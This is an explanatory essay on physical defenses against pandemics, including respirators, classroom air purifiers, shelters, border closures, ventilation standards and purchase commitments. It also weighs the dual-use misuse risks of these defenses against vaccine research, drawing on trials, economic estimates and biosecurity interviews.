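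If the mask proved too weak, he would have people wear a homemade hood over the respirator, with a vacuum cleaner motor supplying filtered air. He also proposes improvised air filtration for homes. About 60 percent of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and the fiberglass in their walls might serve as the filter. Glycol vapor could help, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a ventilated room, compared with 10,000-fold in still air. Breeders already keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms with plastic sheeting and filtered air. He told 80,000 Hours that the home methods work "on paper" and that nobody was studying them full-time.

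Even if these methods met the plan's target, a protection factor of 1,000 to 100,000, they would provide at least 1,000 times less protection than Patel and colleagues require. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations that are built to keep out biological agents, but only about 0.2 percent of the world's people live in those two countries.

People in shelters would also need food, and mirror bacteria might kill crops. Snyder-Beattie's team asked how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and none ever grew again. By his account, the country has about 18 months of food if people eat what now goes to livestock. After that, bacteria that live on natural gas could feed everyone, using about 15 percent of US gas production. Fish farms already use feed made from such bacteria. But workers in sealed suits would have to build about $500 billion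 worth of factories within those 18 months.

A medical solution would also be harder to find. He estimates that all US antibiotic production could protect only about 10 percent of the population, who would have to take the drugs every day. Physical defenses against a saturating pathogen still need research, while those for the fast scenario mostly require buying and distributing existing products.

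### Closing an island's borders

Islands can also try to keep the disease out. Japan, Australia, Taiwan and New Zealand alone hold about 2 percent of the world's people. Public health researchers who compared 193 countries and territories found that places that excluded or eliminated COVID-19 had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, and that their economies grew about as fast as those of other places. One of the researchers complained that biosecurity planners on continents overlook this approach.

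These places were also wealthy and well governed, which may account for part of their success. Against the fast pathogen, an island would have to close its borders before the first infected traveler landed and then make almost no mistakes. If 5 percent of an island's 5 million people were vital workers and infections among them doubled every 3.43 days, one infected worker would lead to half of them being infected in 58 days. But an island that succeeded would need far fewer respirators, mainly for the port and airport staff who handle essential imports.

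Exclusion works poorly in the other two scenarios. In the silent one, infected travelers would arrive before anyone knew to close the border, and no practical quarantine would outlast an incubation period of several years. Sequencing samples from arriving passengers might catch the pathogen sooner. Against mirror bacteria, an island could turn away ships and aircraft but not migrating birds or windblown dust.

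## Do everyday benefits create the demand that an emergency would need?

Air cleaners must already be running to stop the first cases of a new disease, but few schools or offices will buy them just to prepare for a pandemic that may never come. Advocates of clean indoor air hope that people will buy the equipment for its everyday benefits, such as fewer colds and less smoke, and that whatever the ordinary market has built could then be used in an emergency. But the benefits could be too small to create much demand, or the demand could be for products that are of little use in a pandemic.

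### What illness and dirty air cost in an ordinary year

Respiratory infections cost employers slightly more through people who work while ill than through people who stay home. According to the Office of Health Economics' *Employer Costs from Respiratory Infections*, based on a survey of 2,910 British adults in October 2023, infections affect 5.2 working days per employee per year. People take 1.1 of those days off and get 32 percent less done on the other 4.1, so each employee loses about 2.4 days' work. The study puts the cost to employers at £852 per employee and the cost to the country at £44 billion a year.

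Those figures may be high. They imply that each lost day costs about £350, more than twice a typical day's pay, although the researchers consider wages a poor measure of lost output. Multiplying £852 by Britain's roughly 33 million workers gives only £28 billion, so the national total must include something else. Pfizer, which sells vaccines against respiratory infections, commissioned the study.

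Estimates from other countries are also large. *Productivity Costs Due to Respiratory Infections in Denmark* puts the cost at €1.6 billion for full-time workers from January to March 2025. The Global Healthy Living Foundation, an American patient group, estimates that influenza alone cost the US economy nearly $29 billion in the 2023–24 season. All three studies present their numbers as a reason to vaccinate, and none estimates how much of the cost cleaner air would prevent.

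Fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometers, do more lasting damage. Wildfire smoke now kills more than 41,000 Americans a year and could kill another 26,500 to 30,000 a year by mid-century, according to HealthDay's *Wildfire Smoke Now Kills 41,000 Americans a Year, Study Finds*. The underlying paper, *Wildfire smoke exposure and mortality burden in the USA under climate change* (2025), projects up to 1.9 million deaths between 2026 and 2055. Stanford University (2025) puts the damage at up to $608 billion a year by 2050. That is nearly $9 million per death, roughly the value economists place on a life and far more than anyone would save on medical bills.

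Filters remove smoke as reliably as they remove any other particle, so this benefit has stronger support from physics than the claim about colds. But a school purifier cleans a child's air for only about six hours on a school day. Ultraviolet lamps and glycol vapors don't remove smoke, so their everyday value depends almost entirely on preventing infections, the benefit that trials have had the most trouble detecting.

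### Do filters raise test scores?

The largest claimed benefit for schools is better learning. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, the gas company put air filters in every school within five miles. Nobody found pollution from the leak in the schools, so the filters were cleaning ordinary city air. The economist Michael Gilraine estimated that they raised math scores by 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile. The filters cost about $1,020 per classroom per year. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Clean Air in Schools* (2026) calculates that achieving the same gain through smaller classes would cost about 210 times as much.

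Only 18 schools received those filters, and the assignment wasn't random. Randomized trials have found much smaller effects. The largest trial, *Do Air Filters Improve Student Learning?* (Kremer, Romero and Saavedra, 2025), covered 357 public high schools in Bogotá with more than 42,000 final-year students each year. Students in schools with filters scored 0.03 standard deviations higher in 2023 and no higher in 2024. After adjustment for pollution levels and students' backgrounds, the 2023 gain falls to 0.023 and is no longer statistically significant.

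The Bogotá filters also removed very little pollution, lowering fine particles by 0.47 micrograms per cubic meter, from about 11. If that change caused the whole gain in scores, each extra microgram would lower a student's score by 0.089 standard deviations. *Clouded Minds*, by Ferro, Meschi and Pavese, compared Italian pupils' scores on cleaner and dirtier exam days and found that ten extra micrograms lowered scores by 0.044 standard deviations, an effect about 20 times smaller per microgram. The Bogotá effect may be larger because students breathed cleaner air for months rather than one day, or because the filters prevented some infections, but chance is a simpler explanation.

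Other trials have had mixed results. In Barcelona, purifiers removed 87 to 89 percent of the pollutants measured but did not improve the attention of 2,123 teenagers in the short term, according to the Center for Green Schools. In Nebraska, Lau and colleagues found that scores rose equally in classrooms with and without filters. A study in Lahore, where the air is far dirtier, found a gain of 0.15 standard deviations soon after installation, but it disappeared after a long holiday. Schools in very polluted cities may well get some benefit, but schools elsewhere should not count on it.

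### How soon would a classroom purifier pay for itself?

Fewer absences are a better basis for the calculation. Bonan, Granella and colleagues randomly assigned purifiers among 95 classrooms in five Milan primary schools (*The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools*, 2026). They report 17 percent fewer absences, or about 2.1 days per pupil per year, and benefits worth 9.5 to 19 times the cost.

That result is fragile because it depends on a correction the researchers had not planned. They added it because absences in the two groups of classrooms had been following different trends before the purifiers arrived. Without the correction, the absence rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points from about 6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier version, *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (2025), put the reduction at 12.5 percent.

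The Milan prices still make a useful example. Assume that:

- a class has 22 pupils, each absent for 12 days of a 200-day school year, or 264 days in all;
- a purifier costs €2,000 and lasts ten years, with filters and electricity adding €106 a year;
- each absence costs society €130, made up of €73 for health care and €57 for childcare.

The last column of the table is from the perspective of a school district that loses $50 (about €44) in government funding for each day a pupil is absent.

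| Fall in absences | Days saved per class per year | Payback for society | Payback on childcare alone | Payback for the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Milan, corrected) | 45 | 4 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3.3% (Milan, uncorrected) | 9 | 1.9 years | 4.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8.4 years | Never | Never |

"Never" means that the purifier wears out before it breaks even. The €130 is a high estimate, because Bonan and colleagues based the health care part on influenza, and many of the absences a purifier prevents may involve milder illness. With only childcare costs counted, the purifier breaks even over its life if it cuts absences by 2 percent.

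No trial is likely to detect a 2 percent effect, since de Korne and colleagues estimate that detecting even a 20 percent effect takes dozens of schools. A purifier could therefore be either a sensible purchase or a waste of money even if every trial of it had found no effect. Kremer and colleagues make a related argument about rare events, calculating that filters like those in Bogotá would cover their cost if they reduced the chance of pandemic school closures by just 7 percent, whatever they did for test scores. But a school board that wants proof before it spends money is unlikely to get it.

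### Why everyday use might prepare a society

Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, argued in 2025 that everyday use of protective equipment prepares a society for an emergency in ways that stockpiling can't, though he thinks stockpiles help. Factories need regular orders to keep their machines and staff, and a single large purchase doesn't provide them. Products get better and cheaper when people use them, so equipment that goes straight into storage tends to be expensive and badly designed. In a crisis, few electricians would know how to install a lamp that nobody had used before, and people would hesitate to use an unfamiliar device. A government buying equipment that might never be needed could probably afford enough only for the most critical places.

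Kaufman expects that all of these problems would be smaller if perhaps a tenth of rooms already had purifiers or far-UVC lamps, and those rooms would already be protected. He doubts that fear of a pandemic could persuade people to install that many, so the everyday benefits would have to. He would like to see demonstrations whose effects are obvious without statistics, such as kindergartens with half the usual absences. No modern randomized trial has found an effect close to that size.

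The argument about factories is weaker than it appears, because replacing old air cleaners would sustain little production. If a tenth of rooms had air cleaners that lasted ten years, manufacturers would need to replace those in only 1 percent of all rooms each year. In the fast scenario, a vaccine arrives after 130 days. Even if manufacturers increased output tenfold on the first day of the emergency, they would equip fewer than 4 percent of rooms by then. In a slower pandemic, they would have time to equip many more.

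The equipment already in use matters more, because people can move it. About one in four American households owned an air purifier in 2019, according to a survey that Kremer and colleagues cite. That is about 32 million machines. If each supplied 300 cubic meters of clean air per hour, they would provide about four-fifths as much as the 10 million larger units that Patel and colleagues want for vital workplaces. People created this reserve unintentionally, by buying purifiers to deal with dust, allergies and smoke. Families would be reluctant to give up their purifiers during a pandemic, but even a small share would help the first power stations and hospitals to receive them.

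### The boom and bust in masks

Hospitals ran short of N95s in early 2020, and manufacturers took many months to catch up. Everyday demand did help, because builders and factory workers had been buying N95s for decades, and US regulators allowed hospitals to use industrial models. 3M, the largest American maker, doubled its worldwide output within about two months, partly because it had kept spare production capacity since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Ordinary sales alone would not have produced this spare capacity, because 3M had to choose to pay for idle machines.

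Demand for respirators then fell. In January 2023, 3M (2023) told investors that weaker demand and its exit from Russia would together reduce that year's sales growth by 2 percentage points. In its full-year filing, 3M reported a reduction of 1.9 points. According to the Star Tribune, the company expected sales of disposable respirators to return to pre-pandemic levels, reducing revenue by about $500 million. It also cut 2,500 manufacturing jobs, though weak sales of consumer products were a major reason.

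For 3M, $500 million was about 1.5 percent of the previous year's sales. The companies that had started making masks in 2020 had much less other revenue to rely on. Many of the new American makers laid off workers or closed as hospitals returned to cheaper imported masks, so the capacity these companies had added will not be available in the next emergency.

This history supports Kaufman's claim that factories do not survive without regular customers, but it counts against his claim about familiarity. Billions of people wore masks for up to three years, learned where to buy them and saw them become cheap and plentiful. If that had created lasting everyday demand, 3M would not have expected its sales to fall back to where they started. Some people also came to associate masks with rules they resented, so familiarity may have made them less willing to wear one again.

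Sales of air purifiers also boomed. The manufacturer Coway sold more of them in August 2020 than in all of 2017, Fortune (2021) reported. Market analysts expected global sales of home purifiers to grow by 46 percent between 2021 and 2026, to $14.1 billion. Purifiers are more likely than masks to keep their customers because people don't have to wear them and they also remove smoke and pollen.

### Everyday products may be the wrong ones

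Outside industry and health care, respirators have little everyday use in most countries. People in parts of East Asia wear masks when they have a cold or the air is dirty, but these are mostly loose surgical masks. The elastomeric respirators favored in stockpile plans sell mainly to people who work with dust, paint or chemicals. A painter wants to breathe easily and has no reason to filter the air he exhales, so growth in this market would mostly add respirators with exhalation valves, which do little to keep an infected wearer from infecting others.

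People who buy purifiers for everyday use want them to be quiet, which limits how much air they can clean. In Milan, Bonan and colleagues ran the machines at 60 percent of capacity to reduce noise. At that setting, the machines supplied about one air change per hour, less than half the 2.5 that Patel and colleagues want for vital workplaces. The Bogotá program supplied about one small purifier for every 41 students. Two-thirds of the classrooms surveyed had vents that let in outdoor air. Kremer and colleagues list noise, too few outlets and open windows in hot weather as reasons filters might stay off.

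Purifiers also reduce fine particles less when a room is occupied, because people stir up dust, open doors and bring in particles on their clothes. In Lau and colleagues' statistical model of their Nebraska data, plain HEPA machines cut fine particles by about 45 percent in empty classrooms but only 14 percent during lessons. In Milan, the reduction was 41 percent outside school hours and 18 percent during them. An infected child would be in the room during school hours, when purifiers achieve least by this measure.

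Someone who buys a purifier for smog will also run it at the wrong times for a virus. Many models have an automatic mode that slows the fan when a sensor detects few particles. One infected person exhales too few for the sensor to register, so the machine may idle during an outbreak. Staff in Bogotá learned that it was especially important to switch the filters on when pollution was high, but in a pandemic the filters would also need to run when pollution was low. Ventilation has the opposite problem, since bringing in outdoor air dilutes viruses but can fill a classroom with wildfire smoke.

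The seasonal pattern is another hint that the everyday benefit may have little to do with infection. In Milan, the estimated effect on absences was about half as large in winter, when influenza circulates, and was no longer statistically significant. Bonan and colleagues suggest that winter pollution may have stayed harmful even with the purifiers on, or that children may catch winter viruses at close range, where a purifier does little. If the second explanation is right, purifiers bought to reduce absences would be less useful in a pandemic than one might expect from their sales.

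Some of these faults are easy to correct. Owners can turn up a purifier's fan or switch off its automatic mode, and they can cover some respirator valves with tape or a filter. They can't make an undersized purifier more powerful, but they can use several in one room.

Filters also wear out. Some rely on an electric charge that fades, and all eventually clog. In Bogotá, the machine cost $288 and could last eight years, but its filter needed replacing about every nine months. At $54 each, ten replacements would cost $540, nearly twice the price of the machine. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* describes a 2026 prototype that people can rinse and recharge with indoor light. It caught 99 percent of particles for a month and 95 percent over the next two months. The researchers have not yet shown that it can be mass-produced.

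### If the benefits are large, why do so few institutions buy?

Lack of money is only part of the answer. *Why haven't we made it safer to breathe in classrooms?* (Tufekci, 2023) points out that in March 2021 Congress gave American schools $122 billion for the pandemic and its aftermath, which they could spend on better air. Only about 34 percent of districts said they had used any of it for such upgrades. The same money could also pay for tutors and teachers, whose work parents can see.

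The benefit of cleaner air is hard to notice because it consists of infections that don't happen. In the uncorrected Milan estimate, a pupil who would have missed 12 days misses 11.6. No parent or teacher would notice that difference, and one bad influenza season would outweigh it. Schools can't easily measure it either. In CU Anschutz's *Can Portable Air Cleaners Keep Kids Healthy in the Classroom?*, researchers in Colorado said that decision makers need specific numbers on the return, but that schools' routine data cover absences from all causes.

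Teaching people about air pollution may help only for a while. Ruiz Tagle, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) tested an education campaign among Indian students, who became more likely to close windows on polluted days and avoid traffic on the way to school, but these changes were strongest in the first year.

The gains also go largely to people other than the buyer. A school pays for the purifier, while parents save on childcare and the health system saves on treatment. In a California study by Mendell and colleagues, summarized by the Brown University Pandemic Center, raising classroom ventilation from 4 to 7.1 liters per second per person was associated with 3.4 percent fewer illness absences. The study estimated that this increase across the state would save families $80 million a year in caregiving and bring schools $33 million in attendance-based funding, while adding $4 million in energy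 costs.

On those figures, California's schools should have improved their ventilation out of financial self-interest. But the study was observational, so some other difference between classrooms may explain why children in the well-ventilated ones were healthier. The $33 million is also a transfer from the state to its schools, so it doesn't make society richer. A state government that paid for both the ventilation and the attendance funding would lose money on each, unless it counted families' savings as a benefit.

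Employers capture more of the benefit. Respiratory infections among ten people who share an office cost their employer £8,520 a year, if the British estimate is right. A purifier that prevented 5 percent of that would save £426, and a machine like the one in Milan costs less than £300 a year to own and run. The 5 percent is an assumption that no trial has confirmed, and a landlord who owns the ventilation system gets none of the saving. Still, the estimated saving exceeds the cost by enough that split incentives can't fully explain employers' lack of interest. They may not have done the calculation, or they may have decided from the trials that the benefit is too uncertain.

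A quarter of American households have bought an air purifier, which suggests that people value clean air when they benefit from it themselves. But purifiers are hardest to sell for rooms where strangers mix, which are also the rooms where an epidemic spreads.

### Standards, purchasing and promises to buy

Governments could require clean air instead of waiting for people to want it. The main American ventilation standard is Standard 62.1 from ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers. It calls for 6.7 liters of outdoor air per second for each person in a typical classroom but sets no target for airborne pathogens. In 2023, ASHRAE published Standard 241 for infection control. It sets a target of 20 liters per second per person for classrooms, and air cleaned by filters or ultraviolet light counts toward it.

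With 22 pupils and a teacher in a room of 200 cubic meters, ASHRAE Standard 62.1 works out at 2.8 air changes per hour and Standard 241 at 8.3. Nebraska's classrooms averaged 5.5 liters per second per person. At that rate, a class of this size would need about 1,200 cubic meters more clean air per hour to meet Standard 241, which two or three of the purifiers from the Nebraska trial would supply.

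Standard 241 requires this rate only in "infection risk management mode", which a building's managers switch on when the risk is high. Limiting the requirement this way makes compliance cheaper and the noise easier to tolerate, and the equipment is still in place before an emergency. But a school that uses the mode only during outbreaks gets few everyday benefits, and someone still has to recognize the outbreak. The school's equipment is then closer to a stockpile than to a source of the everyday clean air that Kaufman wants.

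| Remedy | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 62.1 | Long established | No pathogen target, and many buildings fall short |
| Standard 241 | Voluntary unless a code, law or contract adopts it | May run only during outbreaks |
| Building rules | Mostly state and local in the United States | Usually reach new buildings first |
| Public purchasing | Programs in some states, cities and districts | Filters need replacing after the grant has run out |
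| Advance purchase commitments | Proposed for far-UVC light sources | Demand lasts only as long as the buyer pays |

A standard does little unless someone checks the air. Lau and colleagues reported in April 2026 that 68 percent of the Nebraska classrooms they measured had less ventilation than 62.1 calls for, although all of them had mechanical ventilation. A system designed to the standard can fall short without anyone noticing if a filter clogs or a damper is closed. Requiring schools to monitor carbon dioxide, which builds up when a crowded room gets too little outdoor air, would reveal many of these failures cheaply. The readings would not show the benefit of filters or lamps, because neither removes carbon dioxide.

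Public purchasing could correct the faults of everyday products. A city that buys 10,000 purifiers can require a stated amount of clean air at a tolerable noise level, a fan that keeps running when the air looks clean, and a contract for replacement filters. Individual parents and teachers don't have that influence over manufacturers. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center, schools still lack guidance on deployment, randomized trials of health effects, and a standard way to count costs and benefits.

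An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at an agreed price once it meets a specification. Donors used one to encourage the production of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. This kind of commitment suits far-UVC, because manufacturers may not risk investing in cheaper light sources without a customer. It would do less for HEPA purifiers, which any school can already order.

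A hospital group or government could have saved the new mask makers of 2020 by contracting to buy a minimum number of masks each year at a price above that of imports, which amounts to paying for spare capacity. A promise to buy a future invention would not have saved them, because they already had a working product. Hospitals are probably the best everyday customers for elastomeric respirators. They need respirators every year, can fit-test their staff and have good reason to insist on models that filter exhaled air. Their orders would keep a production line open, but power station operators and truck drivers would still have to get respirators from a stockpile.

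## Are they harder to misuse than new biotechnology?

Supporters of respirators and filters argue that developing them carries less risk of misuse than developing vaccines and drugs. Some vaccine and drug research is dual-use, meaning that it yields knowledge that could also help someone build a weapon, while research on better masks yields little knowledge of that kind. A funder who fears engineered pandemics might therefore prefer to fund masks even if vaccines looked slightly more useful.

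### How research on a cure could help an attacker

Scientists who design vaccines and drugs study how pathogens infect people and how the body fights back. An attacker could use some of the same knowledge, so this research may enable harm that offsets part of its benefit. Respirator designers study how particles move through fibers and how air leaks around the chin, which doesn't help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous.

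Shulman illustrated the effect with made-up numbers. If a technology has a 60 percent chance of doing some amount of good, x, and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x, a third of what someone who ignored the harm would calculate. He considered barriers and genetic sequencing fairly safe compared with defenses that require a detailed understanding of every possible attack, because gaining that understanding generates information about the attacks, including the ones that nobody can stop.

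Scientists can contribute to misuse without intending harm. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours about a large Soviet institute where most of the staff studied plague believing they were protecting people from it. A small inner circle used their results to develop weapons.

Computer-aided design may make this kind of diversion easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how a generative model built for drug discovery was redirected and listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. These molecules existed only as computer designs, and the review stresses that predicting, designing and building something dangerous are separate achievements. It adds that such tools also speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

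Barrier projects also need different specialists than biotechnology does. Snyder-Beattie and Alley observed that many of the most promising biosecurity projects are not short of biologists, and advised technically minded newcomers to consider other kinds of engineering. Hiring textile engineers and ventilation specialists does not increase the number of people who know how to modify a virus.

### The risk differs from one vaccine to another

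Many newer vaccines use a platform, a standard delivery system that developers can adapt to a new disease. Biosecurity researchers compared the misuse risks of these platforms during the COVID-19 pandemic. They were most concerned about vaccines that use a modified virus as the carrier, since work on these could produce insights into evading immunity and give more people experience in engineering viruses. They saw relatively little risk in RNA vaccines, which don't need a carrier virus.

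A cautious funder can therefore still fund medicine and avoid much of the danger by favoring RNA platforms or carrier viruses that don't cause disease in people. If vaccine developers stopped using viral carriers, only part of the expertise would disappear, because gene therapy researchers use them even more.

Most medical spending has even less to do with weapons. A clinical trial, a vaccine factory or a warehouse full of antibiotics may cost a great deal, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. *The Application of DNA Viruses to Biotechnology* warns that overly strict rules could hold back work on viral carriers that pose no reasonable risk to the public, and credits open virology research with helping to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

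Better oversight is another alternative to cutting the research. A policy paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes a broader official definition of worrying dual-use research and new rules for funding and publishing it. Its corresponding author is Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford.

People disagree about whether oversight could make the most dangerous experiments safe enough. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2025) compares these experiments with the US nuclear weapons program, which lost bombs despite extraordinary precautions. In January 1966, the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain and did not recover the last one until April. The comparison is a good reason to avoid experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it has little bearing on the rest of medicine.

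### Choosing which technology comes first

The argument applies a broader principle called differential technology development, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and sometimes delaying those that increase it. Their model is clean energy, which subsidies helped develop before fossil fuels had done their full damage.

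Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of helpful technology:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an example from biology.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it is. Respirators and air filters belong here.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as an RNA vaccine might do in place of one with a viral carrier.

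The principle works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the same researchers, recalls that Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk or benefit follows from a technology's defining features. A filter is designed to stop particles, so its effects are less likely to surprise people.

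Respirators meet most of his other conditions too. He expects the strategy to work best for simple technologies that already exist and act directly on the problem, and he says that being unglamorous is "often a good sign". A single willing funder can also start a defensive project even if every other funder mistakenly turns it down, whereas stopping a dangerous project requires everyone to hold back.

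But Sandberg also lists faster vaccine development among the technologies that would make biology safer, and suggests vaccines against whole classes of pathogens as a response to risky virus research. Differential technology development is therefore no reason to favor physical defenses over medicine in general. The principle is to fund whatever reduces risk most after subtracting any harm it causes, and that can include a well-chosen vaccine project.

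### Can an attacker engineer around a barrier?

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognize particular features of a pathogen, so a pathogen with different features may escape. A filter instead catches particles according to their size and motion. Snyder-Beattie and Alley call protective equipment "defensively stable" because an attacker can't easily get past a physical barrier by altering the pathogen, and they think ultraviolet light and bleach are similarly hard to evade. The claim is strongest for filters, since lamps and disinfectants have to inactivate the pathogen and some microbes are harder to inactivate than others.

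Snyder-Beattie used two thought experiments to explain this to 80,000 Hours. In the first, an attacker and a defender can each release any substance they like onto one person in a box, and he expects the attacker to win. In the second, ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects one of them. The defender may not be able to save that person, but can build a wall to protect the other nine. He thinks real societies are more like the second case, because people are spread out and a pathogen has to travel between them.

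Cost can still favor the attacker. After September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that the attack it guards against might cost a thousandth as much or less. He accepts that this ratio is alarming but thinks the right test is whether a society that is willing to pay can protect itself at all. He says it can do so against disease, though for a long time it could not against nuclear missiles.

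Snyder-Beattie also considered whether tiny robots might one day burrow through filters. He thought robots that small would have difficulty carrying enough energy, and that defenders could perhaps build similar machines to destroy them.

A barrier is easier to go around than to break through. Every pathogen must enter a body, but no single piece of equipment blocks every route. Filtering the air does not stop a pathogen that spreads by sex or insect bites. People also take off their masks to eat, and a pathogen that causes no symptoms for years spreads before anyone puts a mask on.

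Vaccines can protect people in these situations, whether at the dinner table, in bed or in a mosquito-infested village, with nothing to wear or switch on. Snyder-Beattie's own plan relies on medical countermeasures to end the emergency.

### Defenses built for a fixed list

An expert interviewed by the charity adviser Founders Pledge worried about "pandemic Maginot lines", meaning costly defenses against the threats planners expect that leave a country exposed to a different one. The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France built along its German border in the 1930s. In 1940 the German army went around the main defenses.

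Project BioShield is the US federal program that buys medical countermeasures. By law, its reserve fund can pay only for products against agents that the government has formally determined to be a material threat. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* recommends that Congress remove this limit.

*The Four Pillars* argues that such lists leave out some threats, as most would have left out mirror bacteria until recently, and that an attacker may find a way past the countermeasure for a threat that is listed. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports a growing consensus among biosecurity specialists that cheaper DNA synthesis, automation and computer-aided design have undercut the assumptions behind the list-based approach.

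Attackers can also read the list. In *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, Snyder-Beattie quotes Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet weapons program, who wrote that an enemy who knows troops have been inoculated against anthrax can plan to use something else. Snyder-Beattie describes several ways an attacker might respond to a new countermeasure:

- switch to a different pathogen;
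- modify the original one to overcome the countermeasure;
- take an interest in a pathogen because defenders are studying it;
- give up on biological weapons because they have become less useful.

He also warns that publishing research on countermeasures can help attackers. Suppose there are ten possible attacks, and in an emergency defenders could quickly find an answer to nine of them but never to the tenth. An attacker who doesn't know which one is unstoppable has a 10 percent chance of choosing it. If defenders study all ten in advance and publish the results, they solve nine but show the attacker which one to use. He advises being wary of narrow countermeasures and looking for broad ones.

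Readers of that essay questioned how flexible attackers are. One pointed out that some would strike only once and couldn't learn from failure, and that a well-meaning scientist could cause a pandemic by accident without trying to evade anything. Snyder-Beattie had himself noted that many Soviet weapons scientists specialized in one type of microbe, so they might have kept modifying it when switching to another would have been wiser. In another exchange, a commenter who had called switching "almost certain" to be easier than modifying conceded that this was too sweeping.

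Narrow countermeasures are therefore worth more than the Maginot comparison suggests. They protect against accidents, natural outbreaks and unimaginative attackers, and they force more inventive attackers to attempt something harder. The comparison also applies to physical defenses. The Maginot Line was a strong barrier in the wrong place, and a country that spent its whole budget on clean air would similarly remain vulnerable to pathogens that spread by other routes.

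### Would visible defenses put attackers off?

A government can deter an attack by threatening revenge or by making the attack likely to fail. Strategists call the second approach deterrence by denial. The forum post on broad and passive defenses cited earlier suggests that far-UVC and similar tools could work this way, because a would-be terrorist might decide an attack wasn't worth attempting. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the same logic might make biological weapons less appealing to a hostile AI system.

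A commenter from Founders Pledge liked the idea but pointed out that if good defenses push attackers away from disease, the benefit depends on what they use instead. The commenter expected most substitutes to be less dangerous, citing Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that worked on biological weapons but killed people with chemical ones. The post's author had not considered the question and thought the answer would vary by case. Another participant was less worried, arguing that denial works best against attackers with few resources, for whom disease is probably the most dangerous weapon available because it copies itself.

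That reply is convincing about small groups. A chemical attack can kill many people in one place, but it doesn't spread to other continents. The reply is less convincing about governments, whose alternatives include nuclear weapons.

Deterrence by denial also requires attackers to know about the defense and believe in it. A stockpile of respirators that attackers don't know about will not deter them, and the trials of air purifiers in schools would not convince them that purifiers work well. An attacker who wants disruption more than deaths might be satisfied with an outbreak that forced a country to stay indoors for four months, even if nearly everyone survived. Deterrence would also be almost impossible to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that never happened. It may be an added benefit, but the case for buying the equipment has to rest on its other benefits.

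### Could protection embolden a state?

Contagious weapons are unattractive to most governments because the disease could come back and kill their own people. Snyder-Beattie calls this a strong argument against them in his interview with 80,000 Hours, but the Soviet Union pursued them anyway and may have spent as much as 1 percent of its defense budget on biological weapons. He thinks the program was partly meant for retaliation and partly driven by institutes that wanted funding. If a state could shield its population, it would have less to fear from its own weapons.

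Shulman raised a similar concern about laboratories. Better protective suits and buildings reduce the chance that any one worker causes an accident. But fear of accidents also discourages weapons research, and he acknowledged that removing that fear could cause more harm than the extra safety prevents.

The main reply is that an aggressor would find it hard to keep barriers to itself. If anyone can buy the same respirator, the intended victims can protect themselves too, and an attack achieves less. A population wearing respirators and staying at home would also suffer heavily, so its government would gain little. A secret vaccine would protect an aggressor better, because it lasts, needs no lockdown and is hard for outsiders to notice. The worry therefore applies at least as much to medicine as to barriers.

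This concern is stronger where protection is very unequal. A rich country with shelters and stockpiles might feel safer taking risks with a disease that would devastate its poorer neighbors. Helping those neighbors buy the same equipment would reduce the temptation.

Other governments could also misread the preparations. Snyder-Beattie and Alley warned that rivals might see a huge purchase of protective suits as a sign that the buyer was planning biological warfare, and start their own programs in response. They advised the manufacturer to sell the suits worldwide to show defensive intent. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* therefore advises donors to prefer projects that outsiders can easily recognize as defensive. Classroom air purifiers meet that standard, but a sudden military order for millions of sealed suits may not.

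### Published weaknesses and complacency

Research on shelters and respirators has to describe how they fail, including leaks, poor fit and people removing their respirators to eat, and an attacker can read it too. But most of these gaps are obvious to anyone who has worn a mask, and knowing about them does not help with the difficult part of an attack, which is producing a dangerous pathogen and spreading it. Manufacturers and building managers need to know about leaks to fix them. On balance, it is better to publish general results but withhold the weak points of particular buildings.

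A practical advantage of research on passive defenses is that it can be done openly. Researchers can publish how well a respirator fits or how air moves through a school, and others can check their calculations. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish say newcomers to the study of biological catastrophe are told to stay away from the topic because speculating about weapons could inspire someone to build one, and that nobody can explain the reasons in detail. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* argues that hazardous information makes it harder for the field to acquire and evaluate knowledge.

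A final worry is that people who feel protected will stop trying to prevent pandemics. A legislature that had just bought 30 million respirators might lose interest in laboratory safety or the screening of DNA orders. Specialists don't appear to neglect prevention in this way. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that prevention was "Plan A" and received most of his team's budget. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* reports a $3 million grant to help launch an international biosecurity organization, alongside its work on germicidal light. Politicians may be different, but a successful vaccine program could make them complacent just as easily.

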